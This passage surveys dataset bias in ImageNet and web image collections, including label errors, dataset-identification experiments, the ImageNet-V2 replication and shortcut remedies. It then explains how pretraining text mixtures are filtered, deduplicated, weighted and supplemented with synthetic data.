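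Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then voted on the candidates. They read a definition of the class and selected the pictures that contained it, with instructions to include cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects. A picture needed a convincing majority, and the number of votes depended on the class. Pictures of a Burmese cat might need five votes each, while pictures of a cat needed far fewer. The votes removed irrelevant search results and probably many correct pictures in which the object looked unusual.

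*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) gives evidence of this second effect by rebuilding ImageNet's classes from LAION-400M, a set of 400 million web pictures with accompanying text, and selecting pictures by the text alone. Pictures within a class varied more than in ImageNet. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did worse on the new set and recognised fewer pictures in the more varied classes. A throne mentioned in a caption can look like almost anything, whereas people voting on the picture itself favour thrones that everyone recognises.

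Each picture in ImageNet has one label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains that workers only confirmed or rejected a proposed label, without seeing alternatives. A photograph of a desk with a mouse, a keyboard and a telephone could pass as any of the three, so its label depended on which search query had found it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that more than a fifth of the pictures contain objects from several classes, and that the label often doesn't name the object people consider the main one. Even for pictures of a single object, workers as a group often approved several labels that can't all be right.

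For a picture of such a desk, P(y | x) is split among "mouse", "keyboard" and "telephone" in proportion to how often a search for each word returns similar pictures. Minimizing cross-entropy trains the network to reproduce these proportions, even though they reflect how the search engine works rather than what is on the desk.

The builders checked 1,500 test pictures and found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. More recent checks have found far more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set from scratch, using revised class definitions and suggestions from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the pictures had several valid labels, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder,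 a species that looks nearly identical, after a reverse image search traced the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

The estimated error rate depends on the relabelling protocol. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one, ReaL. The two gave error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%, and they agree on whether the label is right for only 86% of pictures. Both cover the validation set, so the rate in the training set is less certain, although those pictures went through the same kind of search and vote.

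When Volkov and colleagues rescored existing models with the new labels, the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet's original labels rose by at most 1.2 percentage points, while that of multimodal language models, which learn from other data, rose by 5 to 6 points. This difference would be expected if the networks trained on ImageNet had learned its labelling habits along with its objects.

### Dataset signatures

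In a 2011 test called "Name That Dataset", Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 image datasets of the time a picture came from. It did much better than chance, which would not have been possible if the datasets were random samples of the same visual world.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three collections meant to be large and varied. YFCC consists mostly of photographs that people uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014, and CC and DataComp contain pictures and captions from web pages. After training on a million pictures from each collection, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% expected from random guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures as long as they liked, averaged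 45.4%.

Memorisation can't explain the network's score, because the network wasn't trained on the test pictures. As a control, Liu and He divided one dataset at random into three parts. Networks could memorise which picture belonged to which part when there were few enough pictures, but accuracy on new pictures stayed at chance, about 33%.

The cues the network used are harder to establish. Liu and He suspected that it relied on traces of image compression or colour processing, so they blurred the pictures, added noise or changed the colours. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, and was still 68.4% with pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels. They concluded that low-level traces were not the main explanation.

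Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point to a trace that most of these changes don't remove. The datasets' pictures differ in original size, and resizing them to the same dimensions for training leaves faint patterns that depend on that original size. To test whether networks rely on these patterns, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures. Three networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100 × 100 pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common.

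They then shrank each picture, enlarged it again, and subtracted the original from the result, which leaves mainly the effect of resizing. Networks trained only on these differences identified the right dataset 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% for ordinary pictures. When the researchers instead added an extra resizing step that weakened the traces, accuracy fell to 68% to 72%.

These experiments show that resizing traces are enough for a high score. Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that the contents of the datasets hardly differ, but their evidence for this is weaker. They described each picture with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and clustered the descriptions into three groups. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of pictures. But clustering follows the largest differences, for example between animals and buildings, and can miss a smaller, consistent difference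 between datasets. A simple classifier trained on the same descriptions identified the correct dataset for 67% of pictures, though it may have detected leftover traces of resizing.

People can see some of the differences in content. According to *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), YFCC leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and pictures of people together, as might be expected, since its pictures come from a site for personal photographs. The other two datasets contain more advertisements and infographics. DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per picture, possibly because its builders kept web pictures that resembled ImageNet's. If so, this filtering passed ImageNet's tendency to show one large object on to a much bigger dataset.

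Liu and He also measured how well training on one dataset carries over to another. They trained a separate network on each of six datasets, without labels, and calculated its loss on all six. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. The YFCC network, for example, had a loss of 1.76 on YFCC and 2.67 on DataComp, while the DataComp network had a loss of 1.77 on DataComp. A network trained on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of pictures, had the lowest average loss.

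### The rebuilt test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to draw a new sample from ImageNet's own distribution. They collected pictures from Flickr using queries and upload dates similar to the original's, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task as before, and chose ten pictures for each class. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new set, known as ImageNet-V2, and most lost between 11 and 14 percentage points. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

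One possible cause was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set for years. The later models would then owe more of their score to tuning and should lose more on new pictures. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. New accuracy followed old accuracy closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 60% on the old set scores about 46% on the new one, a loss of nearly 14 points, and a model that scores 80% drops to about 69%, a loss of 11. The order of the models hardly changed. This suggests a difference between the two sets of pictures, though it doesn't rule out tuning that hurt every model equally.

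Recht and colleagues then built three versions of the new set from the same candidate pool. For each picture they calculated the selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it as an example of its class. The version with the 11 to 14 point drop matched the original set's selection frequencies, as far as these could be estimated from about ten workers per picture.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
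|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most-selected pictures in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing one rule in the cleaning step changed accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is as wide as the range of accuracies across nearly all the convolutional networks in the study. Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers have trouble with slightly harder pictures.

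*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Each picture received about ten votes, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one round of voting, while the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many poor examples. A candidate that seven workers in ten selected was therefore more likely to have reached that frequency by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same result.

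They give a simple model of the effect. Suppose that true selection frequencies average 50% among the candidates and 60% in ImageNet, each following a particular beta distribution. After matching on n votes per picture, a share n/(n + 4) of the new set has ImageNet's distribution and the rest has that of the raw candidates. With ten votes, the share is 10/14, or 71%, and the true average is about 57% instead of 60%. More votes shrink the error, but no finite number removes it.

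Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per picture on whether its label fit. On average, 85.2% of the votes were yes for the original pictures and 80.7% for the rebuilt set, so the new pictures were harder for people to recognise. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) later attributed much of the drop in accuracy to pictures with several objects, which made up 48% of the rebuilt set and 16% of the original. They tested 315 classifiers and accepted any valid label as correct. The gap between the two sets shrank to less than one point for 78 of the classifiers, but was still as large as 11 for others. However, different teams had relabelled the two sets under different rules, and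 in an earlier sample of 1,000 pictures from each, the shares were 34.4% and 30.0%. If the annotators of the rebuilt set simply listed more of the objects in each picture, the gap would shrink for a reason unrelated to the classifiers.

Human relabelling found wrong labels on 67% of the pictures in the rebuilt set that all 66 of Guo's ImageNet-trained classifiers missed. On the original validation set the figure was 61%, and only 11% of the missed pictures were correctly labelled photographs of one object in which no classifier named anything present. So a test made of pictures that every model fails measures label errors more than difficult recognition.

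The later work leaves a smaller gap than Recht and colleagues reported. The corrections can't be added up because they overlap, since fewer workers may select a picture that contains several objects. The comparison of the three versions doesn't depend on any of these corrections. It shows that classifiers do much better on the most typical pictures, and the workers' votes determine how typical a picture must be to be included.

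### Texture and background

A typical photograph of an elephant shows both the animal's outline and its grey, wrinkled skin. Either is enough to identify the animal, so the training labels don't determine which one a network should use. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by using a style-transfer program, which applies the textures of one picture to the shapes in another.

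Researchers gave a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", followed by the indri (a lemur) and the black swan. Across the experiment, people mostly classified such pictures by shape, while the ImageNet networks mostly classified them by texture.

The researchers then trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the training set in which the program had changed the style of the pictures. Texture no longer predicted the label, but shape still did, and the network learned to rely on shape. ResNet-50 can therefore learn either rule. Its inductive bias leads it to rely on texture in the original pictures, where both cues work, but changing the data is enough to reverse that.

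Backgrounds also affect accuracy in more recent tests. In one type of experiment, researchers combine objects with different backgrounds to make composite images, then look for the pairing that classifiers get wrong most often. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) reports that such a pairing lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, compared with random pairings, on photographs that had not appeared in any earlier composite. Among 15 classifiers whose documentation lists only the 1,000-class ImageNet as training data, the drop was 7.2 points on one set of photographs and 7.7 on another. The objects and labels stayed the same, so the networks must have relied partly on the backgrounds.

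To study remedies, researchers need a shortcut whose strength they can set. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that places water birds and land birds in front of water or land, much like the cows and camels in the previous section. Each combination of bird and background forms a group, and researchers can use the published code to change the backgrounds and the size of each group. Suppose that a training set has 500 birds of each kind and that 95% of each kind have the matching background. Two groups then have 475 pictures each, and the other two have 25 each. A network that uses only the background gets 95% of all pictures right but every picture in the two small groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, which is 0% here.

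### Two remedies for a known shortcut

In the ordinary average loss, the two small groups together have a weight of 5%. Worst-group training instead minimises

max over groups g of R̂_g(f)

where R̂_g(f) is the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. A network that follows the background has its highest loss on the mismatched birds, and it can lower that loss only by learning something about the birds.

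Worst-group training works only while the groups have different losses. A large network can fit all 1,000 training pictures, memorising the 50 mismatched ones if necessary. Every group then has a loss near zero, and minimising the largest group loss no longer favours one rule over another. Regularisation is therefore important, as the full title of the Waterbirds paper says, and the results of Zhai and colleagues suggest that it has to be strong enough to stop the network from fitting every picture. Worst-group training also requires someone to know about the shortcut and record the background of every training picture.

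Last-layer retraining needs fewer such records. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of features, which the earlier layers extract from the picture. A developer keeps the earlier layers unchanged and refits only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. If the earlier layers compute features for both the bird's shape and the background, the new weights can rely on shape.

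An experiment by Liu and He suggests that such features often exist. They took a network that had learned from ImageNet's pictures without labels, kept its weights fixed and trained one new layer to identify whether a picture came from YFCC, CC or DataComp. The new layer was right for 76.2% of the pictures, although the network's earlier training had never required it to tell those collections apart. But retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers never computed, and the developer still needs some pictures of the rare combinations. Neither remedy helps with a shortcut that nobody has noticed, as was the case with the resizing traces until 2026.

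### Data augmentation

Augmenting photographs usually means cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring them and keeping their labels, so that the network learns to give the same answer after these changes. It also makes individual pictures harder to memorise, because the network rarely gets the same pixels twice.

In Liu and He's experiments, augmentation improved a network's accuracy on new pictures and made memorisation harder. With 10,000 pictures per dataset and no augmentation, the network correctly identified the source dataset of 43.2% of new pictures. Random cropping raised this to 66.1%, and a combination of several methods raised it to 72.4%. With a million pictures per dataset, the gain was smaller, from 76.8% to 84.7%. In the control, the three "datasets" were random parts of a single dataset. A network without augmentation memorised 10,000 pictures per part perfectly, but training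 with augmentation failed because no pattern distinguished the parts.

Augmentation leaves a spurious feature as useful in training as before unless it alters that feature. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained their networks with random crops, flips, colour changes and blur, but the networks still relied on resizing traces because enough of the traces remained intact. Training on Stylized-ImageNet reversed networks' preference for texture because the dataset altered texture specifically. A developer who chooses augmentations is therefore choosing which properties the network should ignore.

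### CLIP and the source of its robustness

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learns from web pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of classes. One network processes the picture and another processes the text. A contrastive loss trains them to give similar outputs for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar outputs for a picture and another picture's caption. To classify a new picture, a developer compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a camel" and picks the closest match.

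Classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to show a close linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on a shifted test set, like the one Recht and colleagues found. CLIP did better on shifted pictures than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. It also differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, including its training pictures and their number, its use of captions, and its loss function.

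*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), by Fang and colleagues, tests possible explanations for CLIP's robustness separately. Some experiments use ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet pictures with text, so that a model can learn from language without changing the pictures. Fang and colleagues ruled out training set size, language supervision and the contrastive loss as explanations for the large gain in robustness. Replacing ImageNet's pictures with YFCC's substantially affected robustness. They concluded that the training distribution accounts for most of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help mainly by making large training sets easy to assemble.

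YFCC's pictures come from Flickr, as do many of ImageNet's, so the website alone is unlikely to explain the difference. ImageNet's makers also used a list of classes, targeted searches and a vote that favoured typical examples, while YFCC's makers filtered very little. This fits the LAION experiment, where selecting pictures by text alone produced more variety within each class.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that Fang and colleagues worked with models of low accuracy, and it still treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Replacing one collection with another also changes which objects appear, how often each appears, how much they vary and how many pictures are drawings. The experiment can therefore show that the collection matters, but not which of these properties is responsible.

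Drawings in web collections affect what "robustness" means here. Researchers who took part in Liu and He's study picked out cartoons, logos and stickers as typical of the two web collections. A test made of drawings is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs, but it may be in-distribution for a model trained on web pages. The web-trained model could score well on that test because its training photographs were varied, which might also help with unfamiliar kinds of picture, or because its training set included drawings, which would help only with drawings.

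## How a pretraining text mixture is built and what each step changes

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect for pretraining and decide how often the model sees the rest. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that began in 2007. Ettinger and colleagues built Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for the Olmo 3 models, from 104 snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. The final mixture contains 3.15 billion of those documents, or about one in eighty.

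### From a web page to clean text

A stored page is HTML code, with menus, advertisements and cookie notices around the main text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but this keeps a lot of the surrounding material. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared three extraction programs by training otherwise identical models on their output, each with 1.4 billion parameters (weights) and 28.8 billion tokens of training text. The models were scored on Core, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. The model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7, and the models trained on text from the other two programs scored 24.1 and 24.5. The choice of extractor therefore mattered more than the best quality classifier, which later added 2.7 points at the same size.

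Extraction also determines whether equations and code remain intact. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a parser written to preserve them, because open-source parsers often corrupt or drop them.

Simple rules then remove whole documents. For Dolma 3, they removed about 85% of the original pool:

| Rule, in the order applied | Share of original documents removed |
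|---|---|
| Web address on a blocklist | 0.9% |
| Very short or very long | 40.4% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Heavy repetition within the document | 12.5% |
| Little left after deleting boilerplate lines | 2.8% |
| Not English | 2.4% |
| Too many suspect sentences | 3.7% |

The language filter's share looks small partly because it ran after earlier rules had removed four-fifths of the documents. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that, for a German model, the language filter ran first and kept 0.83% of a snapshot of 2.3 billion documents. The remaining steps left about 1.9 million documents, or 0.08% of the snapshot.

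A filter that improves the prose in a corpus can also remove other kinds of text. C4, an older corpus, excludes every page that contains a curly bracket, which many programming languages use, and drops every line that doesn't end in punctuation. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's rules one at a time. The punctuation rule gave the largest improvement on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. They replaced it with a looser rule that drops documents in which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation. The looser rule removed 10% of tokens. They kept the bracket rule, which removed 2.8% of tokens and helped slightly.

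Reflection's developers avoided this problem by sorting pages into mathematics, code, science and general English, then filtering each group by its own rules. As a check, they applied a standard set of rules to their finished technical web data. Those rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the three technical groups, a total of about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the distinct text in the mixture.

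### Removing duplicates

The same page can appear in many snapshots and on many sites. Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact copies, which cut the web corpus from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion documents. Removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A third pass deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, such as page footers. This removed 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents.

The usual method for near-copies is MinHash. The similarity J of two documents is the number of short word sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in either. A MinHash is a small fingerprint, computed so that two documents have the same one with probability J. Penedo and colleagues calculated 112 fingerprints per document, in 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight matched in any group. The chance of this is

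1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

The probability that MinHash deduplication flags two documents as duplicates is about 5% when their similarity is 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9. These probabilities depend on the number and size of the hash groups, so those settings affect how much near-duplicate text stays in the corpus.

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing more duplicates would help. They deduplicated all 96 of their snapshots together, starting with the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. A model trained on the result did little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated. To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text that had been kept and another on the text that had been removed, after deduplicating the removed text within that snapshot. The model trained on the removed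 text was better. The kept text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online and get copied, while much of the text that appears only once is junk. Deduplicating across all snapshots reduces a good page to one copy and leaves the junk untouched. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, so that a page could still appear once per snapshot, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got a much better model. Their later rules reduced the total to 15 trillion tokens, the size of the finished FineWeb corpus.

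Ettinger and colleagues also treat the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but they remove duplicates across the whole corpus. They then repeat pages that a quality classifier scores highly. In both corpora, some pages count several times in the average loss because the developers decided that those pages deserve it.

### How a quality classifier moves the corpus

A quality classifier learns to distinguish documents chosen as "good" from ordinary web pages, then scores every page in the corpus. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes an early version that used Wikipedia, books and WebText (web pages linked from Reddit) as the good documents. GPT-3's developers kept mostly high-scoring pages but deliberately included some low-scoring ones.

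With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, an ideal classifier gives page x the score

s(x) = P⁺(x) / [P⁺(x) + P⁻(x)]

where P⁺ is the distribution of the positive examples and P⁻ that of ordinary web text. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose that explanatory answers make up 30% of the positive examples and 1% of the web, while news makes up 1% of the positive examples and 10% of the web. If the classifier can only tell these categories apart, an explanatory answer scores 0.97 and a news report 0.09. When a developer keeps the top-scoring tenth of pages, explanatory answers rise from 1% of the corpus to as much as 10%, and news may disappear even if it is well written.

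The classifier that Li and colleagues chose scores text by its individual words and pairs of adjacent words. Its positive examples come from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and from OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as a synthetic set of instructions and answers. The filter therefore moves a mostly human-written corpus towards the style of an AI assistant. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained on the same kinds of example and found that it gave some well-formed, informative pages scores near zero. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news and other text without a question-and-answer format as low quality.

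To compare positive examples, Li and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each, changing only the filter. MMLU is a set of four-choice exam questions, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Positive examples | Share of pages kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
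| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus filtered only by rules, scored 36.9 on Core. Selecting pages that resembled Wikipedia therefore seems to have been worse than using no classifier. The MMLU scores are mostly too close to chance to rank the filters, and Li and colleagues say they couldn't fully examine how much scores vary between runs.

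In a comparison of filters using models with 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens, the model trained on data filtered by the rules alone scored 27.5 on Core. Choosing pages by how many links lead to them lowered the score to 26.1. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6, and using the word-based classifier raised it to 30.2.

Copied test questions probably don't explain the classifier's advantage. When Li and colleagues removed matching MMLU questions and answers from the filtered corpus and trained again, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. But many benchmark tasks are questions with answers, and the filter favours pages in that form, so it may also help by making the training data more like the tests.

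Penedo and colleagues defined quality as educational value. They had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for usefulness in school-level teaching, trained a smaller model to predict the ratings, and kept pages with a predicted rating of at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The filtering raised the accuracy of a 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

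The filtered corpus, FineWeb-Edu, had a larger share of text on education and history than FineWeb and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it were better than models trained on FineWeb at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting general web pages, Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

These two definitions of quality select quite different parts of the web. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) listed the 1,000 websites that contributed most to each classifier's selection from a single snapshot, and only 368 were on both lists. Reflection's developers then built a third classifier. In experiments that changed only the classifier, training with Li and colleagues' version would have needed about 35% more compute to reach the same loss on general web text as training with Reflection's. But its developers also wrote the quality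 criteria and chose the validation text, so the result may not hold for a developer who wants something else from the corpus.

### Choosing the mixture weights

Filtering leaves several sources of very different sizes. The simplest way to combine them is to choose the proportions by hand. The first Llama models used 67% Common Crawl text and 33% text from Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources. Li and colleagues applied these proportions to four versions of Common Crawl. Adding the curated sources raised the Core score by 2.2 points for C4 and by 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for their own classifier-filtered text. The same proportions can therefore help or hurt, depending on how carefully the developer has filtered the web pages.

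Another approach uses a small model, called a proxy, to set the weights. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes an early method, DoReMi (2023), which applies the worst-group training from the Waterbirds experiments to text sources. As the proxy trains, the algorithm gives more weight to sources on which the proxy does worse than a reference model. The developer then trains the large model with the resulting weights.

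Later methods train many proxies on different mixtures and fit a formula to the results. Ye and colleagues proposed one such formula in *Data Mixing Laws* (2025):

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + ... + tᵢₘrₘ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text of kind i, and r₁ to rₘ are the mixture weights of the m sources. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that the mixture can't change, and kᵢ scales the rest. Each tᵢⱼ measures the effect of source j on text of kind i, and is negative if that source helps.

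Suppose the sources are web pages and code, and r is the share of code. If the fitted loss is 0.5 + e^(−3r) on held-out code and 2 + 0.5e^(0.8r) on held-out web text, raising r from 0 to 10% lowers the code loss by 0.26 and raises the web loss by 0.04. Raising r from 10% to 20% lowers the code loss by only 0.19. The sum of the two losses is lowest at 53% code. If the developer counts the web loss five times as heavily, the best share of code falls to 11%. The formula predicts the losses for each mixture, but the developer has to choose how to weight them based on what the model should be good at.

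*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes RegMix, which fitted a regression to the scores of 512 proxy models, each with a million parameters and trained on a billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar procedure, published separately as *Olmix* (2026). Their proxies had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, with about five proxies for every source. Most models this small fail at mathematics and coding problems, so the researchers measured how well each proxy predicted a known correct answer, in bits per byte, a form of cross-entropy where lower is better.

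They fitted one equation per task and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across tasks. In this search, they treated 24 web topics as separate sources and limited how often any source could repeat. When new data arrived during development, they kept the proportions within the existing mixture fixed and treated it as a single source, so they only had to find the balance between old and new data.

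Dolma 3's final proportions differ from those of the cleaned pool:

| Source | Share of cleaned pool | Share of training mixture | Tokens used per token in pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

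Other developers move further from the natural proportions. Not counting pages in other languages, general English pages made up 91% of the tokens in Reflection's crawl. They make up 35% of the final mixture for its Beam model, and code makes up another 35%.

### What code and mathematics do to other skills

To check that their method could aim at a particular skill, Ettinger and colleagues used it to make separate mixtures for question answering, mathematics and code. They trained a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of each. The scores are in bits per byte:

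| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Best for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Best for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Best for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Compromise used for Olmo 3 | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each mixture scored best on its own target, and all of them beat the natural proportions on all three targets. The mixture for code improved question answering by 0.031 and mathematics by 0.100, but these mixtures also changed the balance of web topics, so code may not explain all of the improvement. The mixture for code also did better than the compromise on questions and code, and nearly as well on mathematics, so the trade-offs between the three goals that Ettinger and colleagues cite can't fully explain the compromise's weaker scores.

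The drawbacks of adding a new data source are easier to see in mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues continued training a pretrained model on an even mix of web text and a new source. When that source was 18.9 billion tokens of model-rewritten Python code, the model's score on the coding test HumanEval rose from 21.5 to 35.1, but its MMLU score fell from 56.6 to 54.3. The published comparison has no run that continued on web text alone, so some of that drop might have happened without the code.

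With mathematics, the loss in general performance depended on how narrow the data were. One dataset contained new problems modelled on the training questions of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. It raised the MATH score by 20.7 points per billion training tokens and lowered the MMLU score by 2.9. Ordinary mathematical web pages raised the MATH score by only 1.2 points per billion and left the MMLU score about the same. Ettinger and colleagues call the first result "overcooking", meaning specialisation that reduces general performance.

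### Scarce sources and the order of stages

A developer who keeps only the best pages must repeat them to fill a long training run. Ettinger and colleagues measured this trade-off in billion-parameter models, repeating pages as often as a run of 4.51 trillion tokens would require. Keeping the top 30% of pages, repeated 1.8 times on average, gave 0.880 bits per byte on code, where lower is better. Keeping the top 5%, repeated 11 times, gave 0.930.

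A graded scheme did much better, at 0.719. The final version discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages within each topic and repeats the rest up to seven times, with higher-scoring pages repeated more often. It also beat every fixed cut-off on question answering and mathematics.

Small experiments can make a source look better than it will in a large run, because they repeat it less. If a large run will go through a source four times, a run one-hundredth as long could fill its share from that source without repeating a page. Reflection's developers therefore shrink each source in proportion to the length of the test run, so that small and large models repeat it equally often.

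Some sources are too small to affect a run of several trillion tokens, so Ettinger and colleagues save them for mid-training. They also keep questions with answers and sample conversations out of pretraining, because such data raise benchmark scores so much that the other sources would be hard to compare.

### How well small runs predict large ones

Li and colleagues compared ten ways of making a dataset at several model sizes. Results from models with 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.96 for models with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.98 for those with 2.8 billion. Results from small models were therefore quite good predictors of which datasets were better, at least among methods that differed as much as these.

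Exact settings carry over less reliably from small models to large ones. In Reflection's experiments, the smallest model did best when developers kept the top 15% of English web text and repeated it. The largest models tested did best with the top 30%, so copying the smallest model's setting would have discarded text they could use. The developers extended this trend to the full run and kept 45%, a setting they couldn't test at that size.

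Very small proxies also tend to become inaccurate for harder skills such as mathematics and code because they haven't trained enough, according to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), which proposes model merging as a way to search for mixtures with less compute. The developers of the Laguna models used larger proxies. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that each search used about 60 proxies with roughly half a billion parameters, trained on about 60 billion tokens each, or 3.6 trillion tokens in total. The resulting mixture gave large gains in coding and mathematics. However, the search had optimised for those skills, so the gains show that it reached its targets but are little evidence about other abilities.

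### Text written by language models

Olmo 3's developers label about 58% of its mid-training mixture as synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote or rewrote it. The synthetic text includes worked mathematics, code and step-by-step reasoning. Much of it is based on human text. For one dataset, a model rewrote 9.6 billion tokens of mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion. Training on the rewritten pages raised the score on the MATH benchmark by 4.3 points per billion tokens, compared with 1.2 points for the originals.

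Rewriting keeps much of a page's subject matter but changes its form, and the form depends on which model does the rewriting. Given the same source and instructions, a different model from the one Ettinger and colleagues used had produced only 2.3 billion tokens. They suggest that their own model was simply "chattier".

The main worry about synthetic text is model collapse, in which models lose information about the original distribution as each one learns from the output of the last. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models became steadily worse at predicting the original text, and rare content disappeared first.

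Sampling alone can cause this. If a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand, a sample of a thousand phrases has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data would then give the phrase a probability of zero. No later generation could recover it, so the set of phrases with nonzero probability can shrink over generations but not grow.

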